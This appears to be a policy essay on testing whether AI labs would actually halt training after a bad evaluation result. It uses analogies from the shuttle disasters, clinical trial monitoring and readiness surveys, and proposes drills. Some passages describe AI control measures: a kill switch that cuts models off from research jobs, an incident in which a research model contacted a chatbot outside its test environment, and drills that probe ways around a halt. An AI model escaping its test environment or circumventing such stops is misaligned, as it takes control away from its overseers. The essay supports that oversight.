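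A lab could drift in the same way. If it releases a model after an ambiguous result and nothing terrible happens, the next ambiguous result will look familiar, and an evaluator who objects will have to explain why this one is different. Labs already have some experience of this kind, since in all four cases in which a lab acted on a threshold, it released the model. NASA seems not to have broken the habit after 1986. It kept sorting problems into familiar and new ones, which contributed to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

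A lab can guard against this by adopting an "unable to rule out" rule, so that a worried engineer does not have to prove danger. The lab should also keep every result, including the reassuring ones, and compare each new model with the original standard as well as with the last model it released.

However, NASA had flown the same kind of joint 24 times and could measure the damage. A lab gets only a handful of comparable results, because each model is new and the tests keep changing, so even a careful analyst may find no pattern. The shuttle's failure was also undeniable, whereas people may disagree for years about how much a model contributed to a cyberattack, and a lab could keep a mistaken standard for much longer than NASA did. A lab may also expect a competitor to release a similar model if it delays, a pressure NASA did not face.

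### If-then plans

Psychologists have studied a remedy, called an implementation intention, that has almost the same form as a pre-committed response. It is a plan of the form "If situation X arises, I will do Y." It is more specific than a goal such as "I want to exercise more" because it settles when the person will act and what they will do. The plan seems to work by making the situation easier to notice and the action more automatic, so the person doesn't have to decide again when tempted.

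In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that if-then plans had an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on reaching a goal. If outcomes are normally distributed, the average person with such a plan did better than about 74 percent of those without one. Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Olivia Listrom later analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome.

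These are impressive results for such a simple remedy, but there are reasons to doubt that companies would benefit as much. In the typical study, the same person makes the plan, notices the situation and acts. At a lab, an evaluator notices the result, an executive decides what it means, and engineers carry out the response. Writing down the plan doesn't create a habit in any of them, especially if the executive who signed it has since left. The plans also mostly help people who already want to reach the goal but forget, get distracted or miss their chance. A chief executive with a release waiting is unlikely to forget the commitment, but she may no longer want to keep it.

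It is also less clear when a lab's plan applies than when an everyday one does. A plan to go running on Monday at seven leaves little to argue about, but people can disagree a great deal about whether a model "gives meaningful help to a novice". Many everyday plans also get regular practice, whereas a lab may meet its most serious threshold only once. Drills can replace some of that practice, but participants know that no product is at stake.

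In 2015, Frank Wieber, Lukas Thürmer and Gollwitzer reported on small groups deciding whether to keep investing in a faltering project. Groups with an if-then plan to view the project from a neutral observer's perspective escalated their commitment less than groups that only had the goal of making the best decision. The plan changed how people judged the evidence, which is the step that Schultze and colleagues found to be biased. A lab could borrow the idea by having leaders state, before they discuss a bad result, what they would advise a competitor to do with the same evidence. But the groups were small and their members had no careers invested in the project, so it would be unwise to expect a large effect.

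For a lab, the research gives more support for wording a plan precisely than for expecting a written promise to motivate people. It predicts that a clear trigger and a simple first action will reduce the kind of hesitation OpenAI described in September, when staff were unsure whether to stop a training run. It is much weaker evidence on whether executives will accept losing a product or letting a rival get ahead.

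### How a clinical trial stops

Medical researchers have dealt with executives who are reluctant to stop a drug trial by giving much of the decision to outsiders. In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug reviews the results while the trial is running. Before seeing any results, the committee agrees with the sponsor on when it will review them and what would lead it to recommend stopping. A statistician then sends the committee the results for each treatment group, usually without showing them to the sponsor or the doctors treating the patients. After each review, the committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but it would find it hard to explain to regulators and ethics committees why it had ignored a warning.

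The rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for a difference at the 5 percent level, a single look has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common solution, keeps the overall chance at 5 percent by requiring very strong evidence early on and less later. With five looks, the difference between the groups has to reach 4.56 standard errors at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because they want to protect patients.

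The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the committee needs to be independent. Heart attack patients who develop irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats, so doctors were already prescribing them widely in the belief that they saved lives. The researchers had planned a statistical test only for benefit. Before seeing any results, the monitoring board added a boundary for harm.

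In April 1989, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months, the board recommended stopping both drugs. Of the 730 patients taking either drug, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The difference is about 3.9 standard errors. The researchers stopped the two drugs but continued to study a third, moricizine, for which the board had not seen the same harm. Many experts had been confident about the drugs, and without a boundary set in advance they might have spent months looking for reasons to doubt the result.

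A lab could copy much of this arrangement. Its evaluators could send results to an outside committee on dates fixed in advance, before executives see them, and the committee could publish its recommendation. The committee's members would have no earlier choice to justify, which should reduce the bias found in the escalation experiments. The fixed dates would also prevent the lab from repeating tests until it got a result it liked. But regulators and ethics boards support a trial's monitors, and the committee would need similar support. Otherwise, executives could overrule it as easily as OpenAI's leaders can overrule their Safety Advisory Group.

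The comparison is weakest for the dangers that labs fear most. The heart trial had 78 deaths and a placebo group, while a lab has no catastrophes to count and no control group. Death is also a clear outcome, but experts can easily dispute whether a high score on a biology test means that a novice could make a weapon. And a lab that stops can't be sure of protecting anyone if its rivals continue, whereas stopping the trial protected its patients whatever other drug companies did.

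Stopping rules would suit a model's everyday misbehaviour much better, because labs can observe it many times. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks to test Astra. As an invented example, suppose an acceptable model misbehaves seriously in one task in 1,000. It should produce about 54 cases in 54,000 independent tasks, with a standard deviation of about seven. A model that misbehaved 50% more often would produce about 81, nearly four standard deviations more. A committee could set a boundary for the number of cases before the tests began, but it would miss a model that behaved well only because it detected the simulation.

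## Readiness tests in change management

Even if a committee recommends a halt in time, the organisation's staff still have to carry it out. Change management is the study and practice of helping organisations adopt new ways of working. Researchers in this field use surveys to measure readiness for change, meaning how willing and able an organisation's members are to carry out a particular change.

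Managers measure readiness before a change begins because a low score is most useful then. If a hospital learns in March that its nurses doubt a records system due in June, it can add training, change the plan or postpone the system. Some experts attribute half of all failed large-scale changes to a lack of readiness. That figure is widely repeated but seems closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

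### Weiner's theory

Weiner (2009), in *A theory of organizational readiness for change*, treats readiness as a state of mind that an organization's members share. It consists of change commitment, their shared resolve to carry out the change, and change efficacy, their shared belief that together they can do it. Weiner classes money, equipment and staff numbers as capacity rather than readiness. They affect readiness only through how members judge them, so two hospitals with the same budget can differ in readiness.

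Readiness has to be shared because a complex change needs many people to act together. If half the staff feel ready and half don't, Weiner would say the organisation is less ready, regardless of the average score. He expects more agreement where leaders' words and actions are consistent, where different groups talk to each other, and where people have been through earlier changes together.

Commitment depends mostly on how much members value the change, which Weiner calls change valence. They may value it because they think it is urgent, expect to benefit from it, or trust a colleague who supports it. Weiner also draws on research by Lynne Herscovitch and John Meyer, which distinguished people who commit because they want to from those who feel they ought to and those who have little choice. People who wanted the change cooperated more and were more likely to promote it to others. An engineer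 who stops a training run only because the policy says so has the weakest kind of commitment, and the theory predicts that she will comply at best.

Efficacy depends partly on whether members think they know what steps the change requires, in what order, and how long they will take. It also depends on whether they think they have the people, money, equipment and information, and whether they think they can make the change in their present situation, given the time available and the organisation's internal politics. For instance, a team might know how to shut down a project and have the resources to do it, but doubt that it could do so in the week of a product launch.

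Commitment and efficacy tend to rise and fall together. People who doubt that they can do something often lose interest in it, and people who dread it may play down their own ability. But members may also be sure that they could make a change and not want to make it. This seems likely at a lab that has to stop work on its best model, since the technical part of stopping is fairly easy. A survey that combined commitment and efficacy into one score would give such a lab a middling result and hide its low commitment.

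Readiness is also specific to each change. In Weiner's example, a health-care organisation with an adventurous culture and a good record of past changes could be ready for electronic records but not for a new way of scheduling appointments. Culture and past experience matter only because they affect how much members value the change and how they answer the three questions. By the same reasoning, a lab's skill at launching products quickly is weak evidence of its readiness to withhold one.

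Weiner predicts that if readiness is high, members will start sooner, try harder, persist through setbacks and help each other beyond what their jobs require. The organisation should then carry out the change more consistently and skilfully. A badly designed change will still fail, however well people implement it. Members can also misjudge their abilities, and Weiner expects their judgments to be more accurate when based on direct experience.

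### ORIC

Weiner set out what a survey would need to measure readiness as he defined it. It should name the change and ask what "we" can do rather than what "I" can do. It should measure commitment and efficacy rather than their causes. Its efficacy questions should fit the particular change but still be of some use for others. He found no suitable existing survey, so he and four colleagues later built one, Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change (ORIC).

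*Organizational readiness for implementing change* (Shea, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) describes a readiness test in which respondents rate statements on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". Some statements are about commitment, such as whether people in the organization are determined to make the change and will do whatever it takes. Others are about efficacy, such as whether people are confident they can coordinate the work, manage the politics and handle problems that come up.

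In the first test, 98 students judged how well each statement matched the definitions. Most statements matched well, but "We want to implement this change" scored almost the same as a measure of commitment (3.47 out of 5) and as a measure of how much people value the change (3.32). Shea and colleagues kept it because they thought a clearer context would help, and it performed better in later tests. The ambiguity matters more for an unwelcome change, because people can be determined to do something they don't want to do.

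Next, 140 students each read one of four descriptions of an imaginary hospital and responded to twelve statements as they thought an employee would. Two efficacy statements turned out to measure commitment, so the researchers dropped them, leaving five statements for each part. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people respond to statements meant to measure the same thing, was 0.92 for commitment and 0.88 for efficacy. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. With five statements, an alpha of 0.92 means that the average correlation between pairs of responses is about 0.7.

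Alpha measures only how closely answers to the questions correlate. To test whether ORIC can distinguish between real organisations, the researchers surveyed 311 staff of international aid organisations about using mobile technology to monitor health programmes. Alpha was again about 0.9 for both parts. Ten organisations had enough respondents to compare, and in eight of them colleagues agreed closely enough to justify averaging their answers.

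But the averages barely distinguished the organisations. Only about 9 percent of the variation in commitment scores, and 2 percent of the variation in efficacy scores, came from differences between organisations. If that share is *ρ* and *k* people respond in each organisation, the reliability of an organisation's average is *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). A reliability of 0.7 would therefore require about 24 respondents per organisation for commitment and roughly 115 for efficacy. The sample made it difficult for ORIC to distinguish organisations because all ten scored fairly high, and a sample that included some unready ones might have shown larger differences.

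Researchers now use several versions of ORIC, so scores from different studies are often not comparable. *Guiding the Way*, a 2026 study of nurses, used all twelve statements and reported an alpha of 0.82. *Organizational Factors Moderating Changes in Tobacco Use Dependence Care Delivery* used a 24-item version and surveyed only the leaders of substance-use treatment centres. The leaders' answers about whether the change was worthwhile hardly varied, and alpha for those questions was 0.00. Shea and colleagues had advised against relying on one person, such as the chief executive, to report how ready everyone else is.

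### Holt, Armenakis and the Texas Christian University survey

Daniel Holt and colleagues published a readiness scale in 2007 with four factors: appropriateness (whether the change is right for the organisation), management support, change efficacy, and personal valence (whether the respondent expects to gain or lose by the change). The personal valence items cover, for example, whether employees fear losing status or damaging their future in the job. *Unpacking organizational readiness for change* (Miake-Lye, Delevan and colleagues, 2020) lists 41 items for the full questionnaire, of which 25 make up the four factors.

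Holt's respondents included 264 employees of a government organisation that built information systems for the US Department of Defense and was about to be reorganised. A reorganisation can threaten people's positions, so this setting is closer to an unwelcome halt than most settings studied in this field. Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.94 for appropriateness, 0.87 for management support and 0.82 for efficacy, but only 0.66 for personal valence, the part of the scale that measures personal loss. The lower figure is probably due in part to that part having just three questions.

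Achilles Armenakis and colleagues, also in 2007, published a 24-item scale that covers five beliefs:

- Change is needed.
- This particular change is the right one.
- We can carry it out.
- Our leaders and respected colleagues support it.
- It is worthwhile for me.

They developed the scale in four studies with 500 people in all, including executives on a business course and employees of a manufacturer, a non-profit organisation and a public safety body. Most of these beliefs are causes of readiness in Weiner's theory, so the scale is better at explaining low readiness than at measuring it. It can separate two objections that a manager might confuse. A researcher may agree that a model is dangerous, which is the first belief, but reject the second because she thinks a pause is pointless when competitors will carry on.

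The longest of the main surveys is Texas Christian University's Organizational Readiness for Change (ORC), which Wayne Lehman and colleagues published in 2002 for addiction treatment programmes. Its 116 items cover motivation for change, resources, staff qualities and organisational climate, including pressure to change, training needs, office space, internet access and how well colleagues get on. The developers surveyed 458 staff in 111 treatment units and 135 directors in 101 units. Gagnon, Attieh and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Review of Instruments to Assess Organizational Readiness for Knowledge Translation*, report alphas from 0.69 to 0.88.

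| Survey | What it covers | Items | People surveyed during development | About one named change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIC | Commitment and efficacy | 10 after testing, often 12 in use | 98 and 140 students, then 311 staff of aid organisations | Yes |
| Holt | Appropriateness, management support, efficacy, personal valence | 41 listed, 25 in the four factors | 264 government employees, among others | Yes |
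| Armenakis | Five beliefs about the change | 24 | 500 people in four studies | Yes |
| Texas Christian University ORC | Motivation, resources, staff, climate | 116 | 458 staff and 135 directors in addiction treatment | Mostly no |

Many companies use a commercial model called ADKAR instead. Jeff Hiatt, founder of the consultancy Prosci, devised it to describe how one person changes. The letters stand for awareness of the need for change, desire to support it, knowledge of how to do it, ability to do it, and reinforcement to make it last. A manager scores each element from 1 to 5 and starts with the first that scores 3 or less.

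ADKAR is easy to remember, and its distinction between knowing how to do something and being able to do it is useful. But much of the evidence Prosci offers comes from its own surveys, in which change managers report both how well they managed a change and how well it turned out. A manager whose project succeeded is likely to rate her own management highly too. In 2018 Jeroen Stouten, Denise Rousseau and David De Cremer compared ADKAR and other popular models with academic research on change. They found support for some of the steps these models recommend, but the models themselves rested largely on expert opinion. There seems to be little independent evidence that ADKAR scores predict whether an organisation will carry out a change.

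### How good are these surveys?

Reviewers have criticized readiness surveys for almost two decades. *Measuring organizational readiness for knowledge translation in chronic care* reports that Weiner and two colleagues examined 43 instruments in 2008, and that only seven had been systematically assessed for validity and reliability. A survey is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and reliable if it gives consistent results, and it can easily be reliable without being valid.

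Gagnon and colleagues found 26 readiness instruments for health care in 2014. Eighteen had some evidence of both validity and reliability, and five had no evidence of either. "Some evidence" is a weak standard, so this may be less of an improvement on the 2008 result than it sounds. The Texas Christian University survey did best on validity, with all four kinds of evidence the reviewers looked for. No instrument had more than two of the three kinds of evidence for reliability.

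Miake-Lye and colleagues sorted 1,370 questions from 29 uses of readiness surveys. About two thirds concerned conditions inside the organisation, such as its culture and communications, and only 40, or 3 percent, concerned features of the change. If Weiner is right that people can be ready for one change and not for another, many of these surveys include too few questions about the most important subject, the change itself.

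Researchers also disagree about what readiness is. *Building readiness in community-based organisations*, a 2025 review of attempts to increase readiness, found eight studies that never defined it and four that defined it in different ways.

*Organizational readiness for change* (Caci, Nyantakyi and colleagues, 2025), the most useful recent review, covers 47 health-care studies. Eighteen of them used ORIC, the most common instrument. Forty measured readiness only once, although it can shift as staff leave, budgets shrink or people find out what the change involves. The research was often weak, and only five of the 30 purely quantitative studies met every quality criterion. Many of the others gave too little information to show that their respondents were representative.

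### Do the scores predict what organisations do?

Anyone judging a lab's promise most needs to know whether readiness scores predict what the lab will do. ORIC's developers did not test whether high scores led to better implementation, and they called for others to do so. Results since then have been mixed.

Caci and colleagues describe two studies with contrasting results. In one, scores on the Texas Christian University survey were higher at addiction clinics that had adopted proven treatments. In the other, no part of a different survey predicted whether veterans' clinics offered services designed for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Both findings may be right, because the surveys measure different things. The evidence for Holt's scale is more indirect. A study of an automated pain-monitoring system linked scores on the scale to staff's intention to use the system, which is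 easier to achieve than actual use.

Some of the favourable evidence is very weak. After a patient-safety programme in the British health service, researchers asked staff how ready their organisation had been at the start, and found that the organisations rated as readier had achieved more. But the staff already knew how the programme had gone, and people who have seen a project succeed tend to remember having been ready for it.

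A more troubling result comes from a small study of nine American children's rheumatology clinics that were supposed to introduce a structured way of moving young patients into adult care. Staff scores on the ORIC survey were highest in clinics that were still preparing for the change, and low in those that had started it or withdrawn. With eleven respondents this could easily be chance, and the pandemic disrupted the clinics' plans. But the result would also fit if people are confident until they discover how hard the change is. A lab that has never had to carry out a long halt could score well for the same reason.

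The best recent test comes from Sweden. In *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity*, Sjöberg, Ramö Isgren and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at ten labour wards shortly before the wards introduced a digital form for monitoring births. They used E-Ready 2.0, a 32-item Swedish questionnaire for digital health projects. Over the next nine months, they checked 750 patient records to see how much of the form staff had filled in. Surveying staff first is a strength of the study, because how well the form worked in practice could not influence their answers.

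The three most ready wards completed a median of 85.1 percent of the form's core parts, and the three least ready completed 81.6 percent. Sjöberg and colleagues conclude that readiness is associated with faithful use, and they cite a similar finding from a physical activity policy in early childhood education. But the gap of 3.5 percentage points is small, and ward size could explain it, since the larger wards were both less ready and less thorough.

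The result is also less certain than the study's significance tests suggest, because there were only ten wards to compare. The wards' published averages give a correlation of about 0.48 between readiness and completion of the core parts, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. The ward with the second-highest readiness had the third-lowest completion. Only 282 of the 904 staff who had logged in to the system answered the survey, so the wards' true levels of readiness may have differed from the survey results.

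The answers to individual questions were probably more useful to managers than the total score. About 44 percent of respondents gave a low rating when asked whether management communicated the need for the form, but only 7 percent doubted that colleagues were competent to use it. A manager who saw both figures would know that more training was not the priority.

Together, these studies suggest that readiness scores give some indication of what an organisation will do, but not enough to predict any one organisation's behaviour with confidence. Even a correlation of 0.48 would leave more than three quarters of the variation between wards unexplained.

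### A change that is conditional, sudden and costly

Nearly all of this evidence concerns improvements that organisations had planned for months and that most staff could see a reason for. Caci and colleagues excluded studies of mergers and restructurings, in which people are most likely to lose their jobs or status. A lab's pre-committed response differs from the usual case in three ways, and each creates a problem for the surveys.

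A lab's planned response is conditional, so its staff would be answering about something that may never happen, whereas nurses surveyed about a records system know that it is coming. Staff can agree to the response without facing the consequences, like the questionnaire respondents in Armstrong's study of the drug Panalba. A survey should therefore describe a specific result and a specific response, which ORIC allows because its items refer to one named change. The survey should also be repeated, because confidence measured a year before a bad result may be a poor guide to confidence in the week the result arrives. *Readiness to Change Over Time* tracked both parts of Weiner's theory during a workplace health programme, so repeated measurement is practical, although that analysis did not test whether the scores predicted implementation.

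The response is also sudden, and some of ORIC's efficacy statements, such as the one about supporting people as they adjust, are suited to gradual change. They would fit a pause of several months better than an order to isolate a model within a day. For the first day, Weiner's question about the situation is more relevant than his question about resources, because a lab may have everything it needs and still be unable to act quickly while a launch is under way. Weiner also argues that direct experience makes people's judgments more accurate, which is a reason to ask staff after a drill, when they know how long the steps take.

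Finally, the people who must carry out the response stand to lose from it, and ORIC has no questions about personal loss. Holt's scale includes such questions, as well as some about management support. If employees expect to lose bonuses, status or a chance to publish, their commitment may fall even though they agree with the policy. Holt's three questions on personal loss, with an alpha of 0.66, are a weak measure, so a lab would need to add more and test them first. Armenakis's scale measures whether people believe that this particular change is the right one, which would help a lab find out how many employees agree that the danger is real but disagree with the planned response.

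Studies of unwelcome changes are scarce, but at least one examines a restriction. *Are Danish vocational schools ready to implement "smoke-free school hours"?* applied Weiner's theory to a rule against smoking during the school day, which staff have to enforce and may dislike. The study was qualitative, so it cannot show whether a readiness score would have predicted which schools enforced the rule. It does suggest that the theory's questions make sense for restrictions.

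ORIC is the best starting point for a lab because it is short, refers to a specific change and measures commitment separately from efficacy. Adding Holt's questions on personal loss and management support would fill its largest gap. The Texas Christian University survey is the least suitable, despite its better record on validity, because most of its 116 items describe the organisation's general condition. A well-staffed, friendly and adaptable lab might still refuse to stop. ADKAR could help a manager talk to one reluctant employee, but it was not designed to measure shared resolve across a whole company.

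Low scores on any of these surveys are more trustworthy than high ones. Employees who know what their company has publicly promised have a reason to say it will keep its word, particularly if they suspect that managers can identify them. They have much less reason to say it won't, so if many do, the lab's leaders and anyone relying on the promise should assume there is a problem.

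## Testing a lab's readiness to act on a bad result

Readiness surveys predict conduct too weakly to be relied on alone, so a lab should also rehearse its response to a bad result. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI told Axios it "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. Axios also named Anthropic among the companies planning for an AI disaster, but Anthropic declined to comment, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*.

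The reported scenarios mostly start after the harm has begun. In one, AI agents escape from a test environment, and in another, a cyberattack cuts off banking, power or water. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes executives discussing how the public and politicians would react. A lab could do well in such an exercise and still not know whether its engineers would stop a training run to prevent the disaster.

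The US government's first exercise of this kind with AI companies, in June 2024, also simulated an incident. More than 50 experts spent four hours practising how to share information about a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. All the participants knew that something had gone wrong, whereas people may disagree about whether the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation shows a problem.

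None of these accounts mentions a readiness survey of a lab's staff or a rehearsed halt after a bad evaluation result, though labs may do both in private. The test proposed here combines a survey, two kinds of drill and a check of documents. Other fields have tried most of the parts, but the combination is new, and its pass marks are judgement calls.

### Naming the halt

The survey and the drills should all refer to one specific event. Almost everyone will agree that the lab should pause if a model is dangerous, so such a general question reveals little. "Stop the largest training run for eight weeks after a Critical finding" is much harder to agree to without thinking.

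Respondents also need to know the circumstances of the pause. In an invented example, evaluators can't rule out that the model has reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The lab stops the training run for eight weeks, while smaller runs and ordinary use of older models continue. The model was due for release in ten weeks, and a rival will probably release a similar one in six. Eight weeks is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, so staff can't assume this pause would go as those did.

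A lab can also test how much the length of the stop matters by giving a randomly chosen half of each group a version with a two-week stop instead of an eight-week one. If commitment is much lower for eight weeks than for two, the lab is ready only for the short pauses that labs have already managed. If 75 researchers read each version, and their answers vary as much as the researchers' answers in the worked example below, the survey would detect a true difference of 0.6 points on a five-point scale about 80% of the time.

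### Eight questions for three groups

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The first four statements adapt ideas from ORIC, the short survey based on Weiner's theory. The others cover resources, leaders' support and the fear of personal loss.

| Topic | Statement |
|---|---|
| Commitment | We are determined to carry out this stop. |
| Commitment | We would keep to it for all eight weeks, even if a rival released a similar model. |
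| Efficacy | We could stop the run within an hour of the order, even in the week of a launch. |
| Efficacy | We could prevent the same work from continuing under another name. |
| Resources | My team has enough other useful work for eight weeks. |
| Resources | The company can afford the delay. |
| Leaders' support | Our senior leaders would order this stop if the policy required it. |
| Leaders' support | Someone here could call for this stop without harming their career. |

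The survey should allow "don't know", because many researchers can't judge the company's finances. It would also be informative if half the staff didn't know whether their leaders would order the stop. Before running the survey, the lab should have about ten employees explain each statement in their own words, because ORIC's developers found that some of their own statements measured the wrong thing. The survey should also include two factual questions: who can order the largest run to stop tonight, and which findings would require it?

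The lab should give the same statements to executives, capability researchers (including the engineers who run the training clusters) and safety staff, and report each group's answers separately. Executives know best what the board would accept. Researchers would have to carry out much of any halt and would lose the most from it, while safety staff have seen what happened to earlier warnings. Each group also has its own bias. Executives have a public promise to defend, researchers may want to protect their project, and people who chose to work on safety may be more pessimistic than most. People who study high-reliability organisations treat disagreement between managers and front-line staff as a warning sign in itself.

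### Measuring agreement

An average can hide sharp disagreement, so researchers also measure how closely a group agrees. A common measure is r_wg, which Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed in 1984. It compares the variance of the answers, s², with the variance they would have if they were spread evenly across the scale.

On a five-point scale, evenly spread answers lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points from the middle. The squares of these distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. The formula is therefore

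r_wg = 1 − s²/2

If everyone gives the same answer, s² is 0 and r_wg is 1. If the answers spread evenly, r_wg is 0. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value, although this is only a convention.

Suppose a lab surveys 200 people and gets these invented results for the statement about keeping to the stop for all eight weeks:

| Group | People | Mean | s² | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
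| Executives | 20 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Capability researchers | 150 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Safety staff | 30 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Whole company | 200 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.15 |

The three groups gave very different answers, although the company's average of 3.4 suggests mild confidence. The executives agree that the lab would keep to the stop, while the safety staff largely agree that it probably wouldn't. The researchers are split. Their results are consistent with 87 people agreeing with the statement, 18 in the middle and 45 disagreeing, and those 45 could include the engineers whom the lab most needs to carry out the stop. Researchers make up three quarters of the sample, so the company's average is close to theirs and the safety staff's doubts hardly affect it.

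The safety staff's high agreement score, 0.75, means that their low average reflects a shared view, so leaders should take it more seriously. The researchers' score of 0.10 means that their average describes almost nobody. The next step would be to split the researchers by team, since one team may be ready and another strongly opposed.

The formula can also make agreement look stronger than it is. People tend to say that their employer keeps its promises, so even uninformed answers may cluster near the top of the scale. Researchers sometimes allow for this by replacing the 2 with a smaller number, such as 0.9 for a moderately lopsided spread. The executives' agreement then falls to 0.67. This correction makes less sense for the safety staff, because a habit of giving favorable answers wouldn't produce an average of 2.5.

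A lab should also calculate agreement for each statement separately, because the related formula for several statements gives a higher result as statements are added, even if agreement on each one stays the same. If r_wg for each statement is 0.10, the combined figure is 0.47 for eight statements and 0.69 for twenty, which almost reaches the usual standard.

### OpenAI's 35-second switch

A survey can't establish whether the lab is technically able to stop. OpenAI has partly established this with Control Room, the 35-second stop system it built after the September incident. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, the system covers every research job that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

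CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how Control Room cuts off a research job's access to a model. Control Room gives each job an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has withdrawn it, the software rejects the request. The job's own program may keep running, but it can get nothing more from the model. The cutoff can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

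If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. Raj reports that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a safety mechanism. These are sensible choices, and the switch still works on a model when one researcher's program has a bug. However, OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the switch.

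The switch also covers only part of the promised halt. Control Room acts on requests for model output, and pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text, doesn't need them. A lab that promised to stop a pretraining run would therefore probably need another mechanism. For a halt to last eight weeks, someone must also refuse permission for new jobs that continue the same work. OpenAI could do this by withdrawing the safety case that every job involving AI agents needs.

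None of this helps unless somebody decides to stop. During the September incident, a research model received its first reply from a chatbot outside its test environment at 9:50, according to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026). The monitoring system raised its most serious alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. Staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34.

Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had adopted in August, the on-call teams should have stopped the run by 10:32. They stopped it about two hours late. Infobae argues that the decision was the slow part. OpenAI's own mention of confusion supports this, though the manual shutdown may have taken some of the time. The 35 seconds that Control Room needs are 0.4 percent of the 149 minutes between the reviewer seeing the alert and the run stopping.

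Letting a monitoring system trigger a halt removes human hesitation but will interrupt some harmless jobs. This suits a security breach that the system can detect within minutes. A Critical finding usually rests on several tests and on expert judgement, so people still have to decide whether to act on it.

### A tabletop exercise with an ambiguous result

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an event meet and talk through what they would do as it unfolds. The executives who would make the decisions must attend, because a deputy's caution in the exercise is poor evidence that the chief executive would be cautious too.

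An invented script might begin with a model that completed a simulated attack on a hardened network in two of twenty attempts. One success may have relied on information from the model's training data, but the evaluators think better prompting would have produced more successes. After half an hour, the organiser reveals that a large customer expects the model in nine days. After an hour, a rival announces a similar model. The executives have two hours from the start to say whether the trigger is met, what will stop and who will give the order.

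Observers should record the decision, the time it took and the reasons given. They should note whether anyone asked the evaluators to prove that the model was dangerous, as managers before the Challenger launch in effect asked engineers to prove that launching was unsafe. They should also note whether the executives looked for an exception before deciding whether the trigger was met.

The organiser could give two groups of executives the same evidence but tell one group that the model belongs to a rival. If that group says the rival should stop while the other carries on with its own model, the lab has found a gap like the one in Armstrong's drug study. The groups would be too small for a statistical test, but their reasons would be worth comparing. At least one other script should contain a frightening but harmless result. Otherwise the executives could pass by always choosing to halt, which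 they wouldn't do in practice.

Evidence from other fields offers limited support for exercises. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises and found that participants usually gained knowledge and confidence. They found much less evidence that exercises improved the response to real emergencies.

Organisations often follow up poorly on exercises. In July 2004, Louisiana officials practised their response to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, officials had learned some useful lessons from the exercise, but parts of the plan were still unfinished, and a lack of money had delayed follow-up work. A lab should therefore give every problem it finds an owner and a deadline, then repeat the exercise with a different script.

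### A timed halt

Stopping a training run is harder than discussing how to stop one, so the lab should also interrupt a real run. An organiser would send a realistic alert without telling the staff on duty when to expect it, and observers would record when someone saw the alert, when someone decided to stop, when the order went out and when the run stopped. In the September incident, the first of these intervals was three minutes. Measuring the others separately would show whether the lab needs a faster way to stop a run or a clearer rule for deciding to stop it.

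The drill must also test whether anyone can get around the halt. Engineers should try to restart the work under a new job number, move it to another cluster or continue it with a copy of the model. They should then test restoring the original run from a saved copy, because staff who fear losing months of progress will hesitate to stop it.

If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a four-hour drill would waste $800,000, or about 0.2 percent of the cost of running those chips for 90 days. A large lab can afford that. Google has for years held disaster tests in which it deliberately disables parts of its own systems.

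Nuclear power is a good precedent for limiting the time allowed for the decision as well as for the mechanical response. US rules require a plant's staff to be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of receiving the indications that call for it. Regulators track how often staff make accurate and timely decisions in drills and real events, and a rate below 90 percent over two years brings closer scrutiny. Quick decisions are easier for plants because many of their triggers are instrument readings. A lab can't reasonably expect executives to interpret a complicated evaluation in 15 minutes, but it can require a temporary stop within that time while they consider the result.

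### Who may stop the work

Many dangerous industries give workers stop-work authority, the right to halt a task they think is unsafe without first asking a manager. A 2013 US rule requires offshore oil and gas operators to give this authority to everyone on site when there is an imminent danger, and to protect people who use it from reprisals. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the site decides that the danger is over, and the operator must document that decision.

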